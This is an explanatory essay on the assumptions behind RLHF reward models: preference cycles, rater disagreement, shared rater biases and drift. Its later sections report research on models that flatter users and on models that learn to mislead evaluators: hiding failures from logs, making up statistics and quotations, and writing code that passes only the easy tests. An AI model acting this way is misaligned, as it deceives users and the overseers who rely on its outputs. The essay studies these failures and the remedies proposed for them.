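The synthetic rater of 2017 compared clips by their total game points or robot rewards, and preferences based on totals can't form a cycle. If three clips earn 9, 6 and 2 points, the first beats both others and the second beats the third. The rater's answers didn't follow the logistic curve, because the program never made a mistake on a close call, but they all fit a single ordering. The human contractors also had a fairly simple question to answer, such as which robot was hopping forward better.

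Responses to a prompt can differ in several ways at once. Suppose three answers to a medical question rank as follows:

| | Accuracy | Tone | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

A rater who picks whichever answer is better on two of the three qualities will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *ELSPR* (2025), a study of language models as judges, gives this rule as one way cycles arise. Another is a series of differences too small to notice, like neighbouring shades between yellow and orange. A judge may find each neighbouring pair about equally good and still see a clear difference between the first and last answers.

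### A cycle with three raters

A group's preferences can form a cycle even if each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose three raters compare answers A, B and C. One cares only about accuracy, one only about tone and one only about detail. Each column of the table shows one rater's ranking. Two raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is called the Condorcet paradox.

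A 2-to-1 split means odds of 2, so each score difference would have to be $\ln 2$, or about 0.69:

$$s_A - s_B = \ln 2, \qquad s_B - s_C = \ln 2, \qquad s_C - s_A = \ln 2.$$

The left sides add up to zero and the right sides to about 2.08, so no scores satisfy all three equations.

The best fit gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts a 50% chance for every pair and has an average loss of 0.693. A model that could predict two thirds for each pair would reach 0.637. Fitting two of the pairs exactly raises the average loss to 0.81, because A then scores $2\ln 2$ above C and the model predicts that only 20% of raters prefer C to A, when 67% do.

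With equal scores, ideal training under the KL penalty leaves the three answers in the proportions the original model gave them. That is reasonable, since none of them should be favoured over the others. But the scores don't show that every rater had a clear favourite, because they would have been the same if all three raters had tossed coins.

The result also depends on which pairs the raters see. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that when preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, training finds the model's closest approximation to them, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. If the data contained only A against B and B against C, the model would fit perfectly and rank A well above C, although two of the three raters prefer C to A.

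*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) argues that preference cycles can make a more detailed reward model worse. Coarse features lose information because they don't distinguish some responses. Finer features separate those responses but also expose cycles that no scores can fit. On synthetic data and three real datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Cycles alone can't explain this, because a detailed model whose features include the coarser ones can always reproduce the simpler model's scores, so its best possible fit is never worse.

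### How often cycles should occur

Three responses can be ranked in six ways. Liu and colleagues sampled different mixes of these rankings at random, and about 6% of the mixes produced a cycle. If three raters each pick a ranking at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations are cyclic, also about 6%.

The chance grows quickly with the number of responses. For a fixed panel of at least three raters with random rankings, Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of at least one cycle among $n$ responses is at least

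$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The same holds if some responses are more popular than others, as long as their popularity stays within fixed limits. A language model can write a practically unlimited number of responses to a prompt, so Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models can't fully capture human preferences.

That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. In their model each response has a weight $\lambda$, and the chance that a randomly drawn rater ranks response $i$ above response $j$ is $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with $\ln\lambda$ as the score. So the population that supplies the raters fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, and the cycles appear because a small panel's votes are a noisy sample of it. Asking more people about the same responses would remove the cycles, except among responses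 that are equally popular. (Dong and colleagues describe the result as being about a growing number of raters, but it is the number of responses that grows.)

The theorem also counts a single cycle among thousands of responses as a failure. It doesn't measure how much worse the trained model becomes.

### What the score measures when raters disagree

Disagreement can distort the scores even without a cycle. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's answer but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. The rater's identity is the obvious example. They prove that if raters compare every pair equally often, the learned scores rank responses by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that a response wins:

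$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal A} P(a \succ b),$$

where $\mathcal A$ is the set of responses.

Liu and colleagues give an example with five raters. Two of them rank three responses A, B, C, and the other three rank them C, A, B. C beats each rival by 3 votes to 2, so the majority's order is C, A, B, with no cycle. But A beats B unanimously and gets two of the five votes against C, so it wins 70% of its comparisons, while C wins 60%. The reward model therefore puts A first. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the developer wants, since every rater ranks A first or second and two of the five rank C last.

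The Borda count also doesn't measure how strongly people hold their preferences. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 point from reading about it and 20% gain 10, the average user gains 1.2 points. But 80% of comparisons favour responses that omit the information, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

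Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm, however much data it has, can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone. An algorithm can recover the order if the hidden context acts like random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every response. That is plausible for careless raters, but not for the Pell Grant example, where people disagree about one kind of content.

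They also used real data from Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each group's choices and on both together, then tested them on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into answering harmful requests.

| Training data | Preferred the harmful response to a jailbreak | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
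|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, a range of scores, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In the last row, the reward model predicts a probability distribution over scores, and the ranking uses only the bottom 1% of each response's distribution. A response that is very helpful by one standard and very harmful by the other therefore ranks low. Using only the bottom 1% provided most of this protection. Without it, the same model preferred the harmful response 32.1% of the time, more often than the single-score model did.

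These reward models are old, but later theory supports the same conclusion. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the Borda result to DPO and confirms that anonymous comparisons can't reveal the average reward.

### What pairs can't reveal

Raters may split 50:50 between two responses for at least three reasons. They may all be unsure and answer at random. Half may firmly prefer one response and half the other. Or they may all find the two equally good, or impossible to compare, and pick one only because the form requires it. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that single, anonymous, two-way answers can't distinguish these cases, however many answers a developer collects.

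If the answers are noisy, the developer should average them. If people firmly disagree, the developer might let users choose between versions of the model. If raters can't decide, the developer may need a better question.

Two changes to the questionnaire would separate the cases. One is to ask some raters the same question twice. People who answer at random disagree with themselves as often as with each other, whereas people with firm views agree with themselves. Saravanan and colleagues show that

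$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2},$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two raters disagree, $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one rater gives two different answers, and $\tau$ measures lasting disagreement. If half the raters firmly prefer each response, two raters disagree half the time and no one disagrees with themselves, so $\tau$ is 1.

The other change is to let raters decline to choose, as the 2017 interface did. Saravanan and colleagues tested their methods only on simulated answers. They also assume that a rater's two answers are linked only by the rater's stable views, so raters who remember their first answer would seem to have firmer views than they do.

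Pairwise vote shares also don't reveal which types of rater exist. Suppose half of all raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50:50, just as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. Complete rankings distinguish the two cases, because raters put B first only in the second.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) surveys this work and reports that identifying rater types requires rankings of three or more responses. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that researchers have proposed three-way feedback because two-way labels can mix up groups with different preferences. OpenAI had rankings of three or more responses for InstructGPT but split them into pairs for training, which discarded this information about rater types.

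### Measured violations

There is little direct evidence of cycles in people's comparisons of chatbot responses, partly because common datasets can't show them. A cycle needs at least three responses to the same prompt, and Anthropic's dataset has only two. InstructGPT's contractors ranked the responses, so a cycle could have appeared only when several contractors' rankings were combined.

There is better evidence that people disagree. In the Anthropic data, the distributional reward model attributed 11% of the variation in scores to hidden context when it was trained on helpfulness alone, and 47% when it was trained on both kinds of label. But the researchers already knew that the mixed data followed two sets of instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how much raters disagree when they all have the same instructions.

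The evidence is stronger for choices made by language models, which now supply many of the comparisons. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models compare 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should kill, which US city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each model saw every pair in both orders and with four wordings.

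They tested a condition that any single ordering with independent random noise must satisfy. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at a rate no lower than the larger of those two rates. The earlier example of 73%, 73% and 75% meets this condition even though it breaks the Bradley–Terry formula, so failing the condition is more serious than breaking the formula. Nearly every combination of model and task failed, and the inconsistency remained significant when they held the wording and order fixed. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

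Chawla and colleagues think that a model's answers come from a mixture of consistent orderings, much like the votes of a group. They estimated how many orderings each set of answers required. Gemma 4 31B needed one for the car dilemmas and about three for the jokes. OLMo 3 7B needed almost five for city populations, which have only one correct order. Different values can't explain that result, so some of the inconsistency probably comes from patchy knowledge. The estimate for OLMo is uncertain because the method became less reliable at five orderings in tests on artificial data.

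The study's one human comparison used people's answers to the car dilemmas, which required about 2.6 orderings. These answers came from many people and concerned moral choices, so they can't show how often one person's judgments of chatbot responses form a cycle.

### Alternatives to a single score

One alternative is to predict preferences between pairs directly. A pair model reads both responses and outputs the chance that a rater prefers the first, so it can represent the three-rater cycle exactly. Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, then trains the policy as a player in a game. Two language models each try to write responses that raters prefer to the other's, and the goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

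$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

In the three-rater cycle, a policy that always gave answer A would lose two thirds of its comparisons against one that always gave C. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any opponent, so the solution uses all three answers.

Nash learning doesn't always preserve variety. Liu and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty or ties, the solution is a single response whenever one response beats every other by a majority. In the example with five raters, it would always give C, which two of them like least. They also prove that such winners become rare as the number of responses grows, but this proof assumes the same idealised raters as the proof about cycles. They support Nash learning with theory and simulation, and don't compare trained chatbots.

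Pair models are expensive because comparing $K$ responses with each other takes about $K^2$ evaluations. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, need only $K$. Their general preference model gives each response a list of numbers instead of one. In the simplest version, with $(a,b)$ for one response and $(c,d)$ for another, the log-odds that raters prefer the first are

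$$ad - bc.$$

If the second number is 1 for every response, this becomes $a - c$, the ordinary Bradley–Terry difference. If the three answers in the cycle are instead represented by arrows of length 0.89 pointing 120 degrees apart, each beats the next with log-odds of 0.69, which matches the 2-to-1 votes.

Zhang and colleagues report that their model achieved near-perfect accuracy on a dataset of cyclic preferences, where a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. They built the dataset to contain cycles, so the result shows that their model can represent cyclic preferences, but not how often this helps. Their model also did consistently better on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and language models trained with it improved on AlpacaEval 2.

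Another comparison found almost no benefit from using a pair model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* includes DeepSeek's results for two reward models with 27 billion parameters. Across four benchmarks, the Bradley–Terry model averaged 68.6 and the pair model 69.0. Excluding RewardBench, whose test data may have leaked into training sets, the Bradley–Terry model led 64.3 to 62.9.

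*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes a reward model that gives each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. The probability that one response is preferred to another is the probability that a rating drawn for the first exceeds a rating drawn for the second. This model can represent raters who split into two camps, and even mildly cyclic preferences. A version with 32 billion parameters averaged 74.2 on the same benchmarks, but it started from a different base language model than the DeepSeek pair, so the new scoring method may account for only part of the difference.

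### The case for keeping Bradley–Terry

The best practical argument for a single score is that better data has helped more than better formulas. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected 40 million preference pairs and trained eight reward models on a curated set of 26 million, using only the Bradley–Terry loss. One of the 8-billion-parameter models beat all earlier open reward models on seven benchmarks. Another averaged 79.3, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 75.2.

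Liu, Zeng and colleagues also compared existing reward models built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The original reward model, trained with the standard loss, had a higher average score than every variant trained with a modified loss. They caution that this comparison covers only one series of models.

The success doesn't show that people's preferences fit the formula, because the curation may have improved the fit. In its large automated stage, the pipeline used Bradley–Terry reward models to decide which pairs to keep without further checks and which to re-examine. This probably removed some genuine disagreements along with the errors. The benchmarks also mostly use pairs with an agreed answer. The 8-billion-parameter model that averaged 79.3 scored lowest, 70.6, on the benchmark of real human preferences. Some of the 29 points it missed there may be disagreement that no single score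 per response could predict.

Developers can also make the formula true by choosing how the response pairs are produced. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it holds exactly if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses come independently from two separate sources, such as a strong model and a weak one. The learned score then measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write a given response. This is useful if the strong model is better in the ways people care about, but the comparisons don't use anyone's preferences.

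A more modest defence is that a reward model only needs to get the order right. The error in its percentages also limits how often the order can be wrong. With $\mathcal L$ for the loss, $\mathcal L^*$ for the lowest loss that any pair model could reach, and accuracy measured as agreement with raters' answers, Wills and colleagues show that

$$\text{best possible accuracy} - \text{actual accuracy} \le \sqrt{2(\mathcal L - \mathcal L^*)}.$$

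In the three-rater cycle, the excess loss is 0.057, so the accuracy can be at most 34 percentage points below the best possible. The actual shortfall is 17 points, because equal scores match the raters' choices half the time and a pair model could match them two thirds of the time.

The defence works best when a developer uses the reward model to pick the best of several finished responses, because only the order matters. Even then, the order can differ from the majority's, as it did with the five raters. In training with a KL penalty, the size of the gap matters too. With $\beta$ at 0.1, doubling a response's lead over a rival from 0.3 points to 0.6 means that training multiplies its probability relative to the rival's by about 400 instead of about 20. Two reward models that rank every response identically can therefore produce very different chatbots.

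## Rater mistakes treated as random noise

The Bradley–Terry model treats raters' mistakes as random. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues added another source of random error to it by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. They also dropped the robots' torque penalty, which raters couldn't see.

Both decisions were reasonable for robots. A rater who presses the wrong key doesn't favour one style of hopping over another, and a robot that wastes some motor power still hops. But the decisions assume that mistakes are random and that researchers can drop from the goal whatever raters can't see. Neither assumption is safe for text. Someone who has only skimmed an article can't tell whether a summary of it is accurate, and researchers wouldn't drop accuracy from the goal. Raters then judge by what they can see, such as fluency or confidence, and many of them make the same mistake.

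### Raters who preferred copied sentences

Ziegler and colleagues encountered this problem in 2019. When choosing the best of four texts, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time (guessing would give 25%). They agreed with the hired raters only 38% of the time on cheerful continuations and 46% on summaries of Reddit posts.

Low agreement isn't necessarily a problem. The four texts were often about equally good, and choosing at random between equally good texts does no harm. The gap between 60% and 38% agreement is more worrying, but we can't tell from agreement rates whether the hired raters were careless or had a different standard.

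The summaries suggested a different standard. After training on 60,000 answers from raters, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues then had three raters compare summaries of each of 1,024 articles or posts and used the majority's choice.

| Comparison | First wins, Reddit posts | First wins, news articles |
|---|---|---|
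| Copying model against human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the source against human-written summaries | 97% | 89% |
| Copying model against first three sentences | 45% | 40% |
| Copying model against a model that also learned from human-written summaries | 80% | 74% |

The raters preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries, and a rule that returns the first three sentences of the text beat the trained model.

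One of the researchers' two explanations is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They had told raters to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy, but not copying. When they checked 30 summaries from each dataset themselves, the copying model was accurate in 26 Reddit summaries and 29 news summaries. The model that had also learned from human-written summaries paraphrased more and was accurate in only 11 Reddit summaries and 20 news summaries. If this explanation is right, the raters followed their instructions, but the instructions were incomplete.

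But that doesn't explain why raters preferred copying to human-written summaries. The other explanation is that some raters took a shortcut and mainly checked whether sentences appeared in the source, which is quick and lets a rater get through more work. The team didn't catch this, partly because answers arrived continuously.

Neither explanation involves random error. A majority vote, the usual remedy for careless raters, even makes a shared preference look stronger. If each rater independently picks the copied summary 88% of the time, a majority of three raters picks it 96% of the time.

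### Why more data doesn't help

Suppose a language model answers a question correctly 90% of the time and gives a confident wrong answer the other 10%. Raters compare the two answers, and training uses a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$.

Careless raters might choose at random in 80% of comparisons and pick the correct answer in the other 20%. The correct answer then wins 60% of comparisons, so its reward is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41 points, higher than the wrong answer's. Ideal training then cuts the share of wrong answers from 10% to 0.2%.

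If the raters are careful but 60% of them miss the error and prefer the more confident answer, the wrong answer comes out 0.41 points ahead. Training then raises its share from 10% to 86.5%. The careful raters' dataset therefore produces a bad model, even though the one made up mostly of coin flips produces a good model.

In this case, collecting more answers makes the correct one less likely to win the majority. Its chance is about 25% with 11 raters and about 2% with 101.

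Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) write in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that rater errors cancel only if they are independent and centred on a stable preference. Averaging more answers does not remove a consistent bias in one direction, even if the raters never influence each other. If errors are also correlated, each extra answer adds less information. With a correlation of 0.1 between any two raters' errors, 100 answers give about as much information as 9 independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that stressful working conditions bias raters in a shared direction, but they offer this as a hypothesis to test and have no data on it.

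Some evidence suggests that inconsistent raters differ from consistent ones in more than noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, analysed the PluriHarms dataset, in which people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They counted raters as inconsistent when they gave similar prompts very different scores. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

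Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be lenient, but random answering could produce some of this pattern. Someone who picks numbers at random averages 50, which looks lenient if careful raters give most prompts 80. Pairwise comparisons don't have this problem, since a coin flip favours neither side. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

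### Agreement with the user

The most studied systematic error among raters is a preference for responses that agree with them. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to endorse what the user believes or wants to hear, even when it is wrong. It became widely known in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the origin of sycophancy in Anthropic's comparison data. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or assertive, and fitted a model that predicted raters' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters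 also rewarded truthfulness.

The researchers then wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and compared replies that corrected the user with replies that agreed persuasively. Five crowd-workers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred a correction with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers were judging replies to someone else, so a wish to hear their own views confirmed can't fully explain why they sometimes preferred the agreeing reply. On hard topics, some of them probably couldn't tell which reply was right.

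The reward model for Claude 2, trained partly on human comparisons, scored the sycophantic reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. This test favored the sycophantic reply, because it was the best-scoring of 4,096 attempts and the bare correction explained nothing. When corrections included explanations, the reward model usually scored them higher, but it still scored the sycophantic reply higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

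In another test, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 replies to each prompt, and a reward model picked one. For the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model picked a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. An ideal reward model that always prefers the truth would have done so about 25% of the time, because in those cases no truthful reply was available. So in about half the cases, Claude 2's reward model picked a sycophantic reply even though a truthful one was available.

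Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how such a bias grows during training. Take a prompt that contains a false belief. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's replies that agree with it, and let $m_{\text{agree}}$ and $m_{\text{correct}}$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing and the correcting replies. Ideal training changes the share of agreeing replies by

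$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}})}{p\,m_{\text{agree}} + (1-p)\,m_{\text{correct}}}.$$

In the example where 60% of raters are fooled, $p$ is 0.1 and $m_{\text{agree}}$ is about 58 times $m_{\text{correct}}$, which gives the rise of 76.5 points. If the starting model never agrees with the false belief, $p$ is zero and training has no agreeing answers to amplify.

Because of the exponentials, a few high-scoring replies can outweigh all the others. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99 in 100 agreeing replies score 0 and the remaining one, an unusually persuasive reply, scores 2. The average reward clearly favours correction. Training with a strong penalty, $\beta = 1$, cuts agreement from 10% to 4%. With a weak penalty, $\beta = 0.1$, training instead raises agreement from 10% to 96%, and nearly all of it is the persuasive reply. A directed error is therefore worse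 in training than in a survey, because the policy moves towards the replies that raters overrate most.

Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons and a perfectly fitted reward model, so more data would not fix the problem they describe. They also show that the strength of raters' preferences matters as well as their direction, under the Bradley–Terry model and with weak optimization. If agreement wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but loses 99% of the time in the tenth, the average reward slightly favours correction.

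To see how common the bias is, they added a mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to factual questions. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, choosing the best-scoring of several replies made the answers more sycophantic, and the effect grew with the number of replies. On the other prompts, it made them less sycophantic.

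### Are the raters to blame?

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (late 2026) point out that agreeing with a user is often correct, which weakens the simple explanation that people like flattery and RLHF passes it on. They had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. The model's judgments matched people's about 92% and 93% of the time on two sets of test items.

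The table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable response and how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The last column gives the difference between these two frequencies for claims about morals or relationships that the grader judged invalid, where agreement is a mistake.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference for invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
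| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

Overall the preference for agreement was weak, and much of it came from cases where agreement was appropriate. Even so, if most users in a dataset are right, raters have good reason to prefer agreement, and a reward model may wrongly learn that agreement is good in general.

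The large figure for Chatbot Arena fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues. Chatbot Arena voters judge replies to their own prompts, so a voter with a misconception may reward the reply that repeats it. Independent raters would share the misconception less often. But the three datasets also differ in their instructions, users and topics, so this comparison doesn't settle whether the conjecture is right.

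Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured when sycophancy appears by testing three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. They used one benchmark for giving in to a user's objections, one for echoing political and other opinions, and one for flattering people who ask for advice.

Most of the sycophancy was present before the models had seen any comparisons. On the advice benchmark, the pretrained models scored between 41% and 53%, and fine-tuning on example answers raised this to between 75% and 84%. Training on preferences then increased sycophancy in only four of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

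This is good evidence that preference training wasn't the main source of sycophancy in these three models. It is weaker evidence about raters in general, since another developer's comparisons might have a stronger bias. And if earlier chatbots wrote some of the example answers, the sycophancy in those answers could have come from the chatbots' own preference training.

The raters may still be partly responsible for sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in Claude 2 at the start of reinforcement learning, but argued that training should have removed it if the reward model had strongly penalised it. In five of Yang and colleagues' nine comparisons, the preference stage left sycophancy unchanged or lowered it by at most about six points.

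### Answers that convince without being right

A careful reader can find signs of sycophancy because the user's opinion is in the prompt. Other errors are harder to see, such as those made by raters who observe only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* analyzes this case formally.

In one example from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), an AI agent installs software and the rater sees only a log file. The paper names two ways training can go wrong. In deceptive inflation, the agent learns behaviour that makes the rater overestimate how well things went, such as keeping failures out of the log. In overjustification, the agent does worse than it could have so that the rater doesn't underestimate it, for instance by logging a success at greater length than the rater wants to read. The examples are deliberately simple, and they show that both failures can follow from standard RLHF,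 but not how often they do.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure the effect on real people. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run their own tests.

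The language models had 7 billion parameters. For the reading questions, one reward model learned from people's judgments of similar answers and another from votes in Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward depended only on whether a program passed its two easiest tests, which resembled how the students checked code.

In all three set-ups, correctness barely changed, but people approved of more answers. Their error rates also rose:

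| Task and reward | Approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, people did worse than chance. The trained models made up statistics and quotations that readers found convincing, and defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't being lazy.

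Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge these numbers in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They reviewed the code and found major bugs that, in their view, made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

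The experiment still shows that people accept many wrong answers from a model that has learned to sound right, but it is no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a model.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a separate experiment. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the evaluator's top rating. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. This comparison alone doesn't show how much the misleading language contributed to the higher ratings.

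### Testing the remedies

**Expert raters and more time.** Groups of three to five people with no time limit supplied the correct answers to Wen and colleagues' reading questions. The study's timed readers disagreed with those answers more than 40% of the time even before RLHF, so more time and a second opinion probably help raters a great deal. It is less clear that they help training. The reward model in the table's first row was trained on data from people with no time limit. The resulting policy misled readers about as much as the one trained on Chatbot Arena votes, but the bugs make this comparison weak evidence.

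Expertise alone doesn't produce agreement either, since Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other 60% of the time. These studies didn't measure whether a model trained on experts' comparisons misleads people less than one trained on other people's.

A language model can help a rater by splitting up the task, writing test cases, criticising an answer or arguing against another model. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most research on these methods hadn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that matter here.

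They tested an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activations. It worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but hardly better than chance on their own model. Success at catching planted deception may therefore be weak evidence that a detector can catch errors that arise during training.

A simpler way to help is to change the reward model's input. Sharma and colleagues added an opening exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. When they used the reward model to select the best of several replies, this addition made the selected replies less sycophantic, but the results still fell well short of those from a reward model that always ranks truthful replies highest.

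Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction to the reward that stops training from increasing sycophancy, which is to subtract a fixed amount whenever a reply endorses a false belief. They prove that this penalty changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. The penalty also requires a program that reliably recognises agreement. A reply can agree implicitly, for instance through the facts it leaves out, and the policy could learn to exploit the program's mistakes.

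A rubric removes the rater's unspoken shortcuts, but its author can introduce a bias that affects every judgment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for good-sounding values that might lead an AI judge to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with rubrics that emphasised these values and compared it with one trained with matching rubrics that played them down.

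After 1,000 steps, the emphasised versions produced inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more often. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions. So the wording of a rubric can cause a small error in a particular direction, at least when researchers look for wording that has this effect. The experiment didn't test rubrics against human comparisons, so it can't show which are less biased.

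Wen and colleagues also tested a checkable reward by training models on the true answers instead of a stand-in for human judgment. These models were correct more often, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. This result is the most direct support for any of the remedies, although it comes from the same code base that Chandna and colleagues criticised.

However, the check has to be complete. Wen and colleagues also used a checkable reward for programming, but it covered only the two easiest of about 34 tests per problem, and the policy learned to write programs that looked correct to people who ran similar tests.

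Training on checkable problems does not necessarily fix errors elsewhere either. Two of the models that Yang and colleagues studied, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, were trained with checkable rewards after preference training. Sycophancy rose in five of the six comparisons, mostly by a few points or less, but OLMo 3's score for echoing users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. Maths problems with known answers rarely involve a user with a mistaken opinion, so a model can do very well on them without learning to disagree with anyone.

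## Raters whose preferences stay the same over time

A reward model can learn a shared bias, such as a taste for agreement, because raters show it repeatedly. The usual formulas make the stronger assumption that none of raters' preferences change over time. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y$ and $y'$, they use one fixed probability $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ that a rater prefers $y$. They treat every judgment of that pair as an independent draw with that probability, whether it comes in the first week of a project or the last.

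A stationary rater can still be inconsistent. If someone prefers the first response with probability $p$ each time, two of their answers match with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

A rater who chooses one response over another with a steady probability of 0.8 gives the same answer on two occasions 68% of the time, so they contradict themselves about a third of the time although their preferences haven't changed. If the probability moves from $p_1$ to $p_2$ between the two occasions, the answers match with probability $p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. A move from 0.8 to 0.6 gives 56% agreement, the same as a steady probability of about 0.67.

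A single repeat rate therefore can't separate noise from drift, and the two need different treatment. Collecting more answers averages out noise, but if preferences have drifted, it only gives a more precise estimate of a mix of the old and new preferences.

### One robot task and months of text

Teaching Hopper, a simulated robot, to do a backflip took less than an hour of human feedback, and even the longest experiments of 2017 took only about five hours. Raters' preferences therefore had little time to change.

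Ghafouri and colleagues name three conditions under which answers measure stable preferences: raters understand the criterion the same way, they already have a view, and the form records it without distortion. The question of which robot is hopping forward better nearly meets all three.

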